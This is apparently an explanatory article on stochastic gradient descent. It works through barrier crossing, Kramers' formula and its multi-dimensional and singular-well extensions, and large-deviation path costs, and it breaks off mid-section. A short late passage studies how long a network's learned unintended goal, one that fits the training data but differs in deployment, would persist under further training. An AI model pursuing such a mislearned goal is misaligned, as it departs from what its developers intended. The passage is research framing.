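# How long stochastic gradient descent takes to escape a local minimum under Gaussian noise

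## What does it mean for SGD to be trapped in a basin?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its many variants train most modern machine-learning models. A model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, form a vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on its training data, and training is a search for a θ with low loss. At each step, SGD draws a random sample of the data, computes the direction in which the loss on that sample falls fastest, and moves θ a short way in that direction. The steps are noisy because each sample represents the whole data set only roughly.

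The loss of a neural network can have many low points, some much better than others. A run that has settled near a poor one can leave only if the noise pushes θ far enough uphill to reach a different valley. The first valley a run settles in determines its result if escape usually takes longer than any practical training run, but matters little if escape takes a few thousand steps.

### Two valleys and a pass

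Without the noise, gradient descent repeats the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ),

where the gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of the loss and η is the learning rate, or step size. The update leaves θ unchanged wherever the gradient is zero. A point like that may be a minimum, with higher ground all round, or a saddle, which is a maximum along at least one direction and a minimum along others.

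A loss with only two parameters is enough to show the geometry:

L(x, y) = (3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32)/100 + y²/2.

On a map of the loss, x runs from west to east and y from south to north. One valley has its floor at x = −1, where the loss is 0.27. A deeper valley has its floor at x = 2, where the loss is 0. A ridge separates them along the line x = 0. The lowest point on the ridge, called the pass, is at y = 0, where the loss is 0.32. The pass is a saddle because the loss falls to the east and west of it and rises to the north and south.

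The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes these shapes numerically. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. They are −0.24 and 1 at the pass, 0.36 and 1 on the western floor, and 0.72 and 1 on the eastern floor. Sharpness is the size of the large eigenvalues at a minimum.

The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which noiseless descent ends there. Here the western basin is x < 0 and the eastern basin is x > 0. The barrier height ΔL is the loss at the lowest pass out of a basin minus the loss at the basin's minimum, so it depends on the starting side. It is 0.05 going east and 0.32 going west. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011), a review of the mathematics of barrier crossing, gives a definition that works in any number of dimensions. Of all the paths from one minimum to another, it takes the one whose highest loss is smallest.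 The highest point on that path is normally a saddle with exactly one downhill axis.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that basins and stable states describe a system without noise. In such a system, being trapped is permanent. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), noiseless descent never leaves the basin of a poor minimum, but SGD leaves if a large enough fluctuation occurs, which may be vanishingly unlikely when the barrier is high. For SGD, "trapped" therefore has to be defined in terms of time.

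### The step as gradient plus noise

Let B be the batch size, the number of examples in each sample (or minibatch). The SGD step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ),

where ξₖ is the error, the minibatch gradient minus the gradient over all the data. Every example has the same chance of entering the batch, so the error has mean zero. Its spread depends on how much the examples disagree. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and the data set holds n of them, then Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, show that the covariance of the error is

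C = (1/B − 1/n) Σ

for a batch drawn without replacement. At B = n the noise disappears, as it should. For batches much smaller than the data set the second term hardly counts: with n = 50,000 and B = 125 it takes off a quarter of one per cent. So C shrinks as 1/B.

The usual reason for treating the error as Gaussian is the central limit theorem. The error is an average over B examples, and averages of many independent quantities with finite variance tend towards a Gaussian distribution. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) points out that minibatch sampling does not exactly meet the theorem's conditions, since the examples are not strictly independent and identically distributed. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) plotted histograms of the size of the gradient error over many minibatches for a small network learning to read handwritten digits.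 They found a close match to Gaussian noise, at least for batches larger than about 16. Other researchers have reported much heavier tails.

*On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, by Li, Malladi and Arora, compares training with real minibatch noise to training with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. An image classifier trained with B = 125 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, reached a test accuracy of 89.4% with the real noise and 89.3% with the Gaussian noise. The exact shape of the noise therefore seems to matter little for ordinary training. Escape is a harder test because it depends on rare runs of errors that push SGD out of the basin, and two kinds of noise can give the same accuracy but produce such runs at different rates.

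### From steps to a diffusion

Most escape-time theory replaces the sequence of steps by a continuous random motion. Suppose that each gradient has independent Gaussian error of variance σ² in every direction, and let k steps correspond to a time t = ηk. The model is the Langevin diffusion,

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(2T) dW.

Physicists use this equation to describe a particle that slides down a potential while the molecules of a warm fluid jostle it. X corresponds to θ, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement over a time t has variance t in each direction. T sets the strength of the jostling.

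To find T, match the variances. One SGD step moves θ by an error term of size ηξ, whose variance is η²σ². Over a time t there are t/η steps with independent errors, so the variances add up to η²σ² × t/η = ησ²t. The noise term of the diffusion has variance 2Tt over the same time. The two agree if

T = ησ²/2.

This is the effective temperature, T. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps in a given t but quarters the variance of each, so T falls by half. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, T is proportional to η/B. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) concludes that runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size follow the same diffusion, as long as the diffusion is a good description. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the same proportionality but note that momentum, which carries over a fraction m of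 the previous step, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), and that the scaling breaks down at large batch sizes.

The diffusion model assumes that steps are small enough for the gradient to hardly change within one, and that gradient errors are Gaussian and independent from step to step. Using a single temperature also requires the noise to be equally strong in all directions and at all points, whereas the covariance of real minibatch noise roughly follows the Hessian.

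Hu and colleagues prove that the diffusion approximates the averages of smooth functions of θ under SGD with an error proportional to the learning rate η. But the proof covers a fixed length of time, and the time to escape grows exponentially as η shrinks, so it eventually exceeds any fixed length. Li and colleagues add that proofs of this kind need unrealistically small learning rates, in the worst case exponentially small in the training time. Results for unlimited time exist, but *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) notes that they hold for strictly convex losses, which have a single valley and nothing to escape from. The problem is still open in general. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) says that an extension to SGD would require, among other things, control of the diffusion approximation over the time scale of a transition.

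There are two reasons to keep using the diffusion anyway. First, Li and colleagues found that test accuracy on image tasks in standard settings did not change as they moved from ordinary SGD towards the diffusion. They replaced each full step with l steps of size η/l and combined pairs of minibatches to multiply the noise covariance by l, which kept the temperature fixed. The algorithm approaches the diffusion as l grows. Second, an analysis that doesn't use the diffusion recovers its main prediction. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) analyses the discrete steps directly, because the diffusion approximation does not settle long-run behaviour when there are several valleys. Their later work on the time to reach the global minimum applies the same approach to Gaussian noise of variance σ² and finds an exponent of 2ΔL/(ησ²),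 which equals ΔL/T.

### Certain to leave, perhaps very late

In the western valley, with η = 0.01 and σ = 1 (so T = 0.005), each step adds a random error of about 0.01 to θ in each direction. Halfway up to the pass, the slope is 0.075, so each step also pulls θ back by 0.00075, about a thirteenth of the error. Over many steps the errors mostly cancel while the pull accumulates, so the two are equal after about 180 steps, and beyond that the pull is larger. Near the floor, x fluctuates by about 0.12 around −1, and the pass is a full unit away. θ reaches the pass only after a long run of errors that happen to point east.

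Such a run has some small probability, which is enough to make escape certain. If we divide time into windows long enough for a crossing, and the chance of crossing in each window is at least p wherever in the valley the window begins, then the chance of still being inside after m windows is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. The mean wait is at most 1/p windows, but p can be tiny, even one in a billion. The mean wait grows roughly as exp(ΔL/T), a factor of about 22,000 for the western valley and 6 × 10²⁷ for the eastern one. A state that lasts this long but not forever is called metastable.

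The argument holds only if the noise persists. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero during training, p shrinks with it and escape may no longer be certain. The same is true if every example has zero gradient at the minimum, because every minibatch gradient is then zero there too, leaving no noise to move the parameters.

Berglund reports that in the limit of weak noise, the waiting time is exponentially distributed, so the probability of waiting longer than s times the mean is e⁻ˢ. This distribution, which also describes radioactive decay, is memoryless. After a million steps in a valley, a run's expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start.

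It is hard to tell from a training log that SGD is trapped. In the western valley, the logged loss would hover around 0.275, slightly above the valley's minimum because the noise keeps the parameters moving, and the average gradient would be close to zero. A run that had reached the best minimum of some other loss function would produce the same flat line.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produced such a plateau in a network with 170 parameters and no nonlinear units, trained on a task with two features to learn. They first trained it under a penalty on large weights strong enough to make one feature unlearnable, then relaxed the penalty so that learning both features gave the lower loss. The network stayed on the plateau for about 5,500 passes through the data, or some 44,000 steps, and then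 improved abruptly. From a fresh random start, at the same learning rate and batch size, it learned both features in about 10 passes. After 5,000 passes, the trapped run would have looked converged. But the run from a fresh start was never trapped, so the experiment is evidence that a plateau can be metastable, not that ordinary training often runs into one.

### Three events called escape

Published escape times are hard to compare because researchers stop the clock at different moments.

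Some studies count SGD as having escaped when the parameters θ reach the saddle point, or any point on the basin's boundary. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates the mean time from the minimum to the top of the barrier, and Xie and colleagues ended their simulations on a standard test function at the basin's boundary.

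Others wait until θ has entered the next basin. Berglund measures the time until the path hits a small ball around the other minimum, and Ersoy and Wiesner waited for the test error to fall below a threshold midway between the plateau and its final value. Crossing into the next basin takes only about twice as long on average as reaching the pass, because the ground there is level and a run that reaches it falls back about as often as it goes on. θ also doesn't stay near the pass for long. Hu and colleagues find that the number of steps needed to leave a saddle grows only slightly faster than in proportion to 1/η, which comes to about a thousand steps in the two-valley example.

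Reaching the lowest minimum can take longer than entering the next basin. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) measures the time SGD takes to come close to the global minimum, however many valleys it visits on the way. In the two-valley example, a run that starts in the west valley can only escape to the other one, so entering the next basin and reaching the lowest minimum are the same event. With a third valley on the far side, the times to do each can differ exponentially, because the run may first fall into a deeper trap and have to escape it.

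Under a looser definition, SGD has escaped even before it reaches the pass out of the basin. Hu and colleagues prove their exponential law for exit from a small region around the minimum, and *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019) likewise counts a run as escaped once it has moved a set distance from the minimum. If that region lies well inside the basin, θ can leave it without climbing the whole barrier, and will usually slide back.

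| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L, ΔL | loss; barrier height, from a basin's minimum to its lowest pass |
| η, B | learning rate; batch size |
| C, σ² | covariance of the minibatch gradient error; its variance per direction when equal in all directions |
| T = ησ²/2 | effective temperature |
| k, t = ηk | number of steps; the corresponding time in the diffusion |
| τ | mean escape time, in steps or in t as stated; its inverse is the escape rate |
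| N | training budget, the number of steps a run can afford |

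## Why does the waiting time grow exponentially with the height of the barrier?

Within a valley, the share of SGD runs at a given height falls by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 each time the loss rises by T. Runs are therefore about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times sparser at a pass 10T above the valley floor than on the floor. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers used this relationship to derive a formula for the waiting time of a Brownian particle, including the number that multiplies the exponential. The same mathematics applies to the Langevin diffusion used to approximate SGD.

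The derivation is simplest with a single parameter x. The valley floor is at a and the pass is at b, with another valley beyond it. The height of the barrier is ΔL = L(b) − L(a). The noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere.

### Density falls by a fixed factor for every T climbed

Picture a very large number of independent runs in the same valley, and let P(x) be their density at x. The net flow of runs past x towards the right, per unit of the diffusion's time t, is the probability current

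J = −L′(x) P − T dP/dx.

The first term comes from the slope, which moves every run downhill at a speed equal to the gradient. The second comes from the noise, which pushes runs left as often as right. Because more runs start from the crowded side of any point, the noise causes a net flow from high density to low.

Long before a typical run escapes, the runs in the valley settle into a steady pattern in which the two flows almost cancel. Xie and colleagues compare the valleys to calm lakes joined by rapid rivers. Water may rush along the rivers while the surface of each lake stays level. Setting J = 0 inside the valley gives

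(dP/dx)/P = −L′(x)/T.

A small climb that raises the loss by δ therefore lowers the density by a fraction δ/T. Successive climbs compound, as interest does, and the result is an exponential:

P(x) = P(a) exp(−(L(x) − L(a))/T).

The density of runs at the saddle point is exp(−ΔL/T) times the density at the minimum. This factor depends on the barrier's height ΔL but not on the distance to the saddle point, so a long gentle slope and a short steep one reduce the density equally if they rise to the same height.

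### Current divided by population

The escape rate is the number of runs that cross the pass per unit time, divided by the number still in the valley. Xie and colleagues calculate the two separately.

Most of the runs in the valley sit close to a, where the loss is nearly a parabola, L(x) ≈ L(a) + ½L″(a)(x − a)². Their density is then a Gaussian bell of width √(T/L″(a)), and the area under it is the population

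n = P(a) √(2πT/L″(a)).

For the current, suppose that we remove each run as soon as it reaches a point c some way down the far side, so that P(c) = 0. The valley leaks so slowly that the current is practically the same everywhere between a and c. If it were not, runs would pile up somewhere along the way. The expression for the current can be rewritten as

J exp(L/T) = −T d/dx [exp(L/T) P].

Integrating from a to c leaves only the end values on the right, and the one at c is zero:

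J ∫ₐᶜ exp(L(x)/T) dx = T P(a) exp(L(a)/T).

The integrand on the left has its peak at the pass and falls away quickly on both sides. Near the pass the loss is an upside-down parabola, so this integral is also Gaussian:

∫ₐᶜ exp(L(x)/T) dx ≈ exp(L(b)/T) √(2πT/|L″(b)|).

Solving for the current gives

J = P(a) √(T|L″(b)|/2π) exp(−ΔL/T).

In the ratio J/n the unknown P(a) cancels, and so does every T outside the exponential. The escape rate is

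J/n = (1/2π) √(L″(a)|L″(b)|) exp(−ΔL/T),

and its inverse is Kramers' formula for the mean escape time:

τ ≈ 2π/√(L″(a)|L″(b)|) × exp(ΔL/T).

Here τ is in units of t, and dividing it by η gives the number of steps. Smaller curvature at either the minimum or the top of the barrier lengthens the wait. A wide minimum gives runs more room to spend time away from the top of the barrier, and on a flat top they wander back and forth for longer before the slope takes them down one side.

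In the lecture notes *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, Chakraborty (2026) links the prefactor to the duration of one escape attempt. A displacement from the minimum decays in a time of about 1/L″(a), so each interval of that length is a new attempt to reach the top of the barrier, which succeeds with a probability of order exp(−ΔL/T).

### Reaching the pass takes half the time

The calculation of the current removed runs only when they were well down the far side of the barrier. If we remove them at the pass instead, the integral over exp(L/T) covers only the uphill half of its bell-shaped peak, so the current doubles and the mean waiting time halves.

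Chakraborty finds the same factor of two from an exact result, which does not assume a steady current. For a run that starts at x₀, the mean time to reach c is

τ = (1/T) ∫ exp(L(y)/T) [∫ exp(−L(z)/T) dz] dy,

where y runs from x₀ to c and z runs from the far left up to y. The inner integral measures the population behind y. The outer one measures how hard it is to get past the high ground. When T is small, Gaussian approximations to the two integrals give Kramers' formula again, and half of it if c is the pass.

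Both results agree with a run having an even chance of crossing each time it reaches the pass. Half the runs cross on the first arrival, a quarter on the second, and so on, for an average of two arrivals per crossing.

The choice of where to stop the clock matters little beside a misjudged barrier, since raising ΔL by only 0.7T also doubles the wait.

### A double well in numbers

Take the loss

L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4.

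It has two equally good minima, at x = −1 and x = 1, where the loss is zero. The pass is at x = 0, where the loss is 1/4. The second derivative is 3x² − 1, so the curvature is 2 at each minimum and −1 at the pass. Kramers' formula becomes

τ ≈ (2π/√2) exp(0.25/T) ≈ 4.44 exp(0.25/T).

Let the gradient error have variance σ² = 1, so that T = η/2. The number of steps is τ/η.

| Learning rate η | Temperature T | ΔL/T | τ in units of t | Mean wait in steps |
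|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 10 | 98,000 | 2 million |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves to a different valley every few thousand steps. At 0.01, escaping a valley would take about 70 billion years on a computer running a million steps per second. The shorter steps account for only a factor of ten in this slowdown, and the lower temperature accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

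The effect of halving the learning rate also depends on its starting value. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the number of steps by about 300, whereas going from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A larger batch also lengthens the wait because it reduces σ². Doubling the batch size at η = 0.1 halves T and raises the mean wait from 6,600 steps to about 980,000.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the barrier height. At η = 0.02, raising the barrier from 0.25 to 0.30 without changing the curvatures would make the wait about 150 times longer. Predicting the escape time to within a factor of two therefore requires knowing the barrier height to within 0.7T, which is 0.007 here.

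At η = 0.1, the exact double integral gives a mean waiting time of about 730 units of t. Kramers' formula, which uses the Gaussian approximations, gives 660, about 10% too low. The error is about 4% at η = 0.05 and keeps shrinking as T falls.

### Barriers that are too low for the formula

Kramers' formula holds only when ΔL is much larger than T. Xie and colleagues give a rule of thumb that ΔL/T should exceed about 6. Chakraborty explains that when ΔL and T are comparable, a run crosses the barrier before it has settled in the valley, so the waiting time depends on where the run started and there is no single escape rate.

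In the double well, ΔL equals T at η = 0.5, and the formula gives a mean wait of 24 steps. But the distribution of runs around the minimum has a width of 0.35 and the top of the barrier has a width of 0.5, while their centres are only 1 apart, so it makes little sense to treat them as two separate Gaussians. The random error in a single step is also half the distance to the top of the barrier, so a continuous diffusion no longer describes SGD well. This failure matters little for deciding whether a run is trapped, because a barrier no higher than T does not hold a run for long.

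In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) prove bounds on the mean time to leave a region around a minimum that hold even when T is not small. For a run that starts at the centre of a ball of radius R in d dimensions, with equal noise in all directions, their lower bound is R²/(2dT). Pure noise would take this long on flat ground, so the bound does not include the effect of the climb. Their upper bound grows exponentially in 1/T and requires noise along only one direction, but its exponent depends on the steepest slope and the size of the region, and can be far larger than ΔL/T. The bounds guarantee a finite mean escape time, but they are too far apart to replace Kramers' formula as an estimate.

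### Many parameters

A network has many parameters, and a run can miss the pass on either side as well as fall short of it. The calculation is still current divided by population, with two changes. The population is now a Gaussian integral over all d directions at the minimum. The current is the one-dimensional current multiplied by the width of the pass in the other d − 1 directions. Let H_a and H_b be the Hessians at the minimum and at the pass, and let −μ be the one negative eigenvalue of H_b. The ratio gives the Eyring-Kramers formula:

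τ ≈ (2π/μ) √(|det H_b|/det H_a) exp(ΔL/T).

A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the prefactor, everything in front of the exponential, combines all the curvatures at the two points. As Berglund notes, they do not all act in the same direction:

- Lower curvatures at the minimum lengthen the wait, because the valley has more room at low loss.
- Lower curvature along the route over the pass also lengthens it, as in one dimension.
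- Lower curvatures across the route shorten it, because a broader pass is easier to find.

In the two-valley loss of the previous section, with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the curvatures give a prefactor of 21 for escape from the western valley. Multiplying this by the exponential, 22,000, and dividing by η gives a mean wait of about 47 million steps. If the north-south curvature at the pass were 0.01 instead of 1, the pass would be ten times as wide and the wait would fall to 4.7 million steps. From the eastern valley, where the barrier is 0.32 instead of 0.05, the wait is about 9 × 10³⁰ steps. The prefactor for that crossing is 15, so the curvatures slightly shorten the wait, and the increase comes from the higher barrier.

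When a valley has several passes, the escape rates through them add up. A hundred equally low and equally wide passes make escape a hundred times faster than one such pass, as much as lowering a single barrier by 4.6T would. Xie and colleagues point out that more dimensions may mean more such passes.

With very many parameters, the prefactor can matter as much as the exponential. Suppose the pass curves 1% more sharply than the valley floor in every direction across the route. Each such direction multiplies the wait by √1.01, or about 1.005. A thousand of them multiply it by about 145, and a million by more than 10²¹⁶⁰. If the pass is 1% less curved instead, the wait shrinks by a comparable factor. Barrier height alone then predicts the waiting time poorly, because a low pass can be so narrow that runs almost never go through it. Small departures from the Gaussian shape also add up over the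 directions, so the formula may become accurate only at a much lower temperature in a large model than in a small one.

### From a physicist's argument to a theorem

According to Berglund, the chemist van 't Hoff first proposed an exponential law for reaction rates, and Arrhenius then gave it a physical justification. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 later supplied the prefactor. Their arguments were convincing, but they did not bound the errors in their approximations.

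Mathematicians proved the exponent before the prefactor. Around 1970, Wentzell and Freidlin used large-deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of very unlikely paths, to show that T log τ approaches ΔL as T goes to zero. This limit does not determine the prefactor. Multiplying τ by 1,000, or by 1/T³, would not change the limit, because T log 1,000 and T log(1/T³) both go to zero as T does.

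Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein first proved the full formula in 2004, for a loss with two minima and one ordinary saddle between them. The relative error is at most of order √T |log T|^(3/2), so the true mean time divided by the formula's value tends to one as T goes to zero.

Berglund explains their method through an analogy with electricity. Each minimum has a small ball around it, and h(x) is the probability that a run starting at x reaches the first ball before the second. h behaves like the voltage between the two metal plates of a capacitor, equal to 1 on the first plate and 0 on the second. The mean escape time is the population of the first valley divided by the capacitor's capacity, just as Kramers divided a population by a current.

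The population is a Gaussian integral, so only the capacity remains to be estimated. The capacity equals the smallest energy that any voltage profile between the two plates can have. Any trial profile therefore gives an upper bound, and the one-dimensional solution for a run crossing the pass is a good trial. The lower bound comes from counting only the energy inside a small box around the pass, and only the part due to changes along the route. The two bounds approach each other as T goes to zero.

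The proof relies on reversibility, which means that once the diffusion has settled, it moves between any two places equally often in each direction. Dynamics with momentum are not reversible. Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process*, proved a formula of this type for a particle with both position and momentum, the physical counterpart of SGD with momentum. The problem had long been open, partly because the noise acts directly on only half of the variables, the momentum. Chakraborty notes that inertia changes the prefactor but not the exponential.

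All these theorems describe the limit as T goes to zero with the loss function and the number of parameters fixed. They do not specify how small T must be for a given network.

### When the minimum is a whole curve

The Eyring-Kramers formula assumes that the minimum is an isolated point with positive curvature in every direction. The minima of overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their data, often don't meet this condition.

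A model with two weights is enough to see the problem. Let it multiply its input by u and then by v, and suppose that the right answer is to leave the input unchanged. A suitable loss is

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)².

Doubling u and halving v does not change the output, so every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum and the curvature along the curve is zero. The determinant of H_a is therefore zero, and the formula gives an infinite escape time. This result is wrong because the Gaussian integral for the population is valid only if the runs have a Gaussian distribution around one point, and here they spread out along the curve.

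A flat direction across the pass causes the opposite error. The determinant of H_b is then zero, so the formula predicts a waiting time of zero. Berglund works through an example in which the loss at the pass rises as the fourth power of the distance in one direction across the route. The correct prefactor there shrinks only as T^(1/4), because the pass, though wider than an ordinary one, still has a finite width at any positive temperature.

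In *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, Yingli Wang and Lingjiong Zhu (November 2026) derive the escape time for valleys whose minima form a connected set, which may have corners or crossings. They replace the curvatures at the minimum by a measurement of volume. Set the loss on the floor to zero, and let V(s) be the volume of the part of the valley where the loss is below s. As s goes to zero,

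V(s) ~ A s^λ (log 1/s)^(m−1),

where A is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Both come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions.

Some small cases show what the two numbers measure:

- **An isolated minimum with ordinary curvature.** The region of loss below s is an ellipsoid with every axis proportional to √s, so its volume is proportional to s^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1.
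- **The curve uv = 1.** The region is a strip of width proportional to √s. If the weights have an upper limit, so that the strip has a finite length, its area is proportional to √s. Hence λ = 1/2, compared with 1 for an isolated minimum in two dimensions.
- **Two lines of minima that cross.** For L = x²y² in a square around the origin, both axes consist of minima. The region widens where they meet, and its area is close to 2√s log(1/s). Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

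If the minima form a smooth k-dimensional set and the loss curves upwards in all remaining directions, then λ = (d − k)/2. A smaller λ means more of the parameter space has very low loss.

### Powers and logarithms in front of the same exponential

Wang and Zhu prove that the mean time to reach the other well is

τ ~ C T^(λ−d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) exp(ΔL/T).

They write ε for the temperature T. The waiting time is again the population divided by the current. The density of runs falls off as exp(−L/T), so most of the population lies where the loss is below a few times T, and its size is proportional to V(T), or T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1). The current over an ordinary pass is proportional to T^(d/2) exp(−ΔL/T), as before. Dividing the population by this current gives the formula.

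The constant C contains the volume coefficient A and the curvatures at the pass:

C = A Γ(λ+1) √|det H_b| / (μ (2π)^(d/2−1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For an isolated minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the power of T and the logarithm both disappear. In that case A Γ(d/2+1) equals (2π)^(d/2)/√(det H_a), and C becomes the classical prefactor (2π/μ) √(|det H_b|/det H_a).

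Wang and Zhu work out an example with two parameters, x and y, both of them angles. One well is the full circle x = 0 and the other is a single point. The curvature across the circle is 1 − cos y, which is positive everywhere except at y = 0, and this one flat spot is enough to produce a logarithm. The well has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With the numbers filled in, the mean time to cross from the circle to the point is

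τ ≈ 1.5 T^(−1/2) log(1/T) exp(0.744/T).

When T falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the prefactor (the part in front of the exponential) grows from about 20 to about 69, a factor of 3.4, while the exponential grows by a factor of about 7 × 10²⁵. The geometry of the well lengthens the stay, but the height of the barrier has a far larger effect. The prefactor values are uncertain because formulas with logarithms approach their limits slowly. At T = 0.05 the logarithm is only 3, so terms that the formula leaves out could still be a sizeable fraction of the total.

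In a network with many flat directions, the power of T may be more than a minor correction. If the minima form a smooth k-dimensional set, the factor is T^(−k/2). At T = 0.005, this is about 14 for one flat direction and about 10¹¹⁵ for a hundred, and C can also change greatly with k. For any fixed network, the exponential dominates as T goes to zero, but perhaps only at temperatures far below those of real training.

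This estimate holds only if the pass itself has no flat directions, which is doubtful for a network whose weights can be rescaled. If doubling one weight and halving another never changes the loss, a pass normally lies on a curve of equally high passes. The additional crossing points increase the current and can cancel some or all of the extra powers of T from the valley floor. The model with loss (uv − 1)² avoids this only because its pass is at u = v = 0, the one point that rescaling doesn't move. Wang and Zhu's theorem requires a single pass with nonzero curvature in every direction, and they leave flat passes and several competing passes to future work.

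Their other assumptions also differ from the conditions of ordinary training. They assume that the noise has the same strength in all directions and at all points. Minibatch noise vanishes at minima that fit every example perfectly, so a constant temperature there would require another source of noise, such as noise added on purpose. They also assume that the parameters live on a torus, where each coordinate returns to its starting value after a fixed distance, so the total volume is finite. Without a limit on the weights, the strip around uv = 1 has infinite area, and the formula gives no finite time. The theorem gives only the mean waiting time, and Wang and Zhu note that the chance of a crossing within a given training run depends on how the waiting times are distributed around that mean.

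### How long a learned behaviour might last

Wang and Zhu's question came from an online research agenda called Math for AI Safety. Several solutions can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently once the model is in use. For example, a network may have learned a goal that matches the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. If the intended and unintended solutions lie in separate wells, the escape time measures how long the unwanted behaviour would last under further noisy training. By the formula, it would last longer in a well with a smaller λ, even if the barrier were no higher.

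Wells are sets of parameters, however, and two of them may contain the same model. Wang and Zhu say that linking wells to behaviours requires comparing the model's predictions or internal representations as well as its loss. In the two-weight model, for example, the minima form two curves separated by a barrier of height 1, one with u and v both positive and the other with both negative. Since uv = 1 on both curves, the model would compute the same function after a run eventually crossed the barrier as it did before.

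## How long does SGD take to reach the lowest minimum?

Kramers' formula gives the time to cross one saddle under Gaussian noise that is equally strong everywhere. To reach the lowest minimum, SGD may have to cross several saddles, and it may fall into minima that are off the direct route. The large-deviation theory of Freidlin and Wentzell covers these longer paths and allows other kinds of noise, but it gives only the exponent in the formula for the time.

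### The cost of a path

The theory assigns each path γ(t) a number that measures how unlikely the noise is to push θ along it, where t = ηk as before. The slope alone would give θ the velocity −∇L. For θ to move at the path's velocity γ̇, the gradient errors have to supply the difference, γ̇ + ∇L.

For Gaussian errors of variance σ² in each direction, the probability density of an error falls off as exp(−|ξ|²/(2σ²)). Errors at different steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. There are 1/η steps in each unit of t, so the probability that SGD stays close to γ is roughly exp(−S/η), where

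S(γ) = (1/(2σ²)) ∫ |γ̇ + ∇L|² dt.

This integral is the action of the path. Following the negative gradient adds nothing to the action, because γ̇ = −∇L makes the integrand zero. Any other motion increases it.

When the learning rate η is small, small differences in action between paths make large differences in their probability. At η = 0.01, a path with an action of 0.6 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than one with an action of 0.5. Nearly all escapes therefore stay close to the path with the least action, and the number of attempts before one succeeds is about exp(S/η), where S is the action of that path. As in Kramers' formula, the length of an attempt affects only the prefactor.

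The quasi-potential is the least action needed to get from one point to another, over all paths and durations. It plays the same role as barrier height in Kramers' formula.

### The cheapest way up a slope

For equal Gaussian noise, completing the square gives the quasi-potential exactly:

|γ̇ + ∇L|² = |γ̇ − ∇L|² + 4 ∇L·γ̇.

The product ∇L·γ̇ is the rate at which the loss changes along the path, so its integral is the total climb. The action becomes

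S(γ) = (1/(2σ²)) ∫ |γ̇ − ∇L|² dt + (2/σ²) (L(end) − L(start)).

The first term is never negative, and it vanishes when γ̇ = ∇L. The cheapest way to climb is thus to retrace the path of noiseless descent in reverse, at the same speed. A path out of the basin has to rise by at least ΔL, so its cost is at least 2ΔL/σ². (The reversed descent would take forever to leave the exact minimum, where the slope is zero, but paths that start with a tiny push come as close to this cost as we like.) The number of steps therefore behaves as

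exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)) = exp(ΔL/T),

with the same exponent as in Kramers' formula.

A climb is most likely at the speed of descent. A run that climbs the same route at c times that speed has an action of (c + 1)²ΔL/(2cσ²), which is 12.5% above the minimum for both c = 2 and c = ½. The fast climb needs larger errors, while the slow one needs errors that counteract the slope for longer. In the double well of the previous section, with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, either speed raises the exponent from 50 to 56.25 and makes the path about 500 times less likely.

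Hu and colleagues applied this theory to SGD in 2017. They allowed the noise covariance to vary with position, as long as there is some noise in every direction. For the diffusion that approximates SGD, they showed that η times the logarithm of the mean exit time tends to a positive constant as η goes to zero, whatever the starting point inside the region. The constant is the lowest value of the quasi-potential on the region's boundary. The number of steps needed to escape a minimum therefore grows exponentially in 1/η. Their theorem does not give the size of the constant for a particular network.

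### What a diffusion leaves out

The diffusion approximation uses only the covariance of the gradient error, but the exponent for SGD itself can depend on the error's whole distribution. For instance, if we replace the Gaussian error in the double-well example with an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance is still 1, so the approximating diffusion doesn't change.

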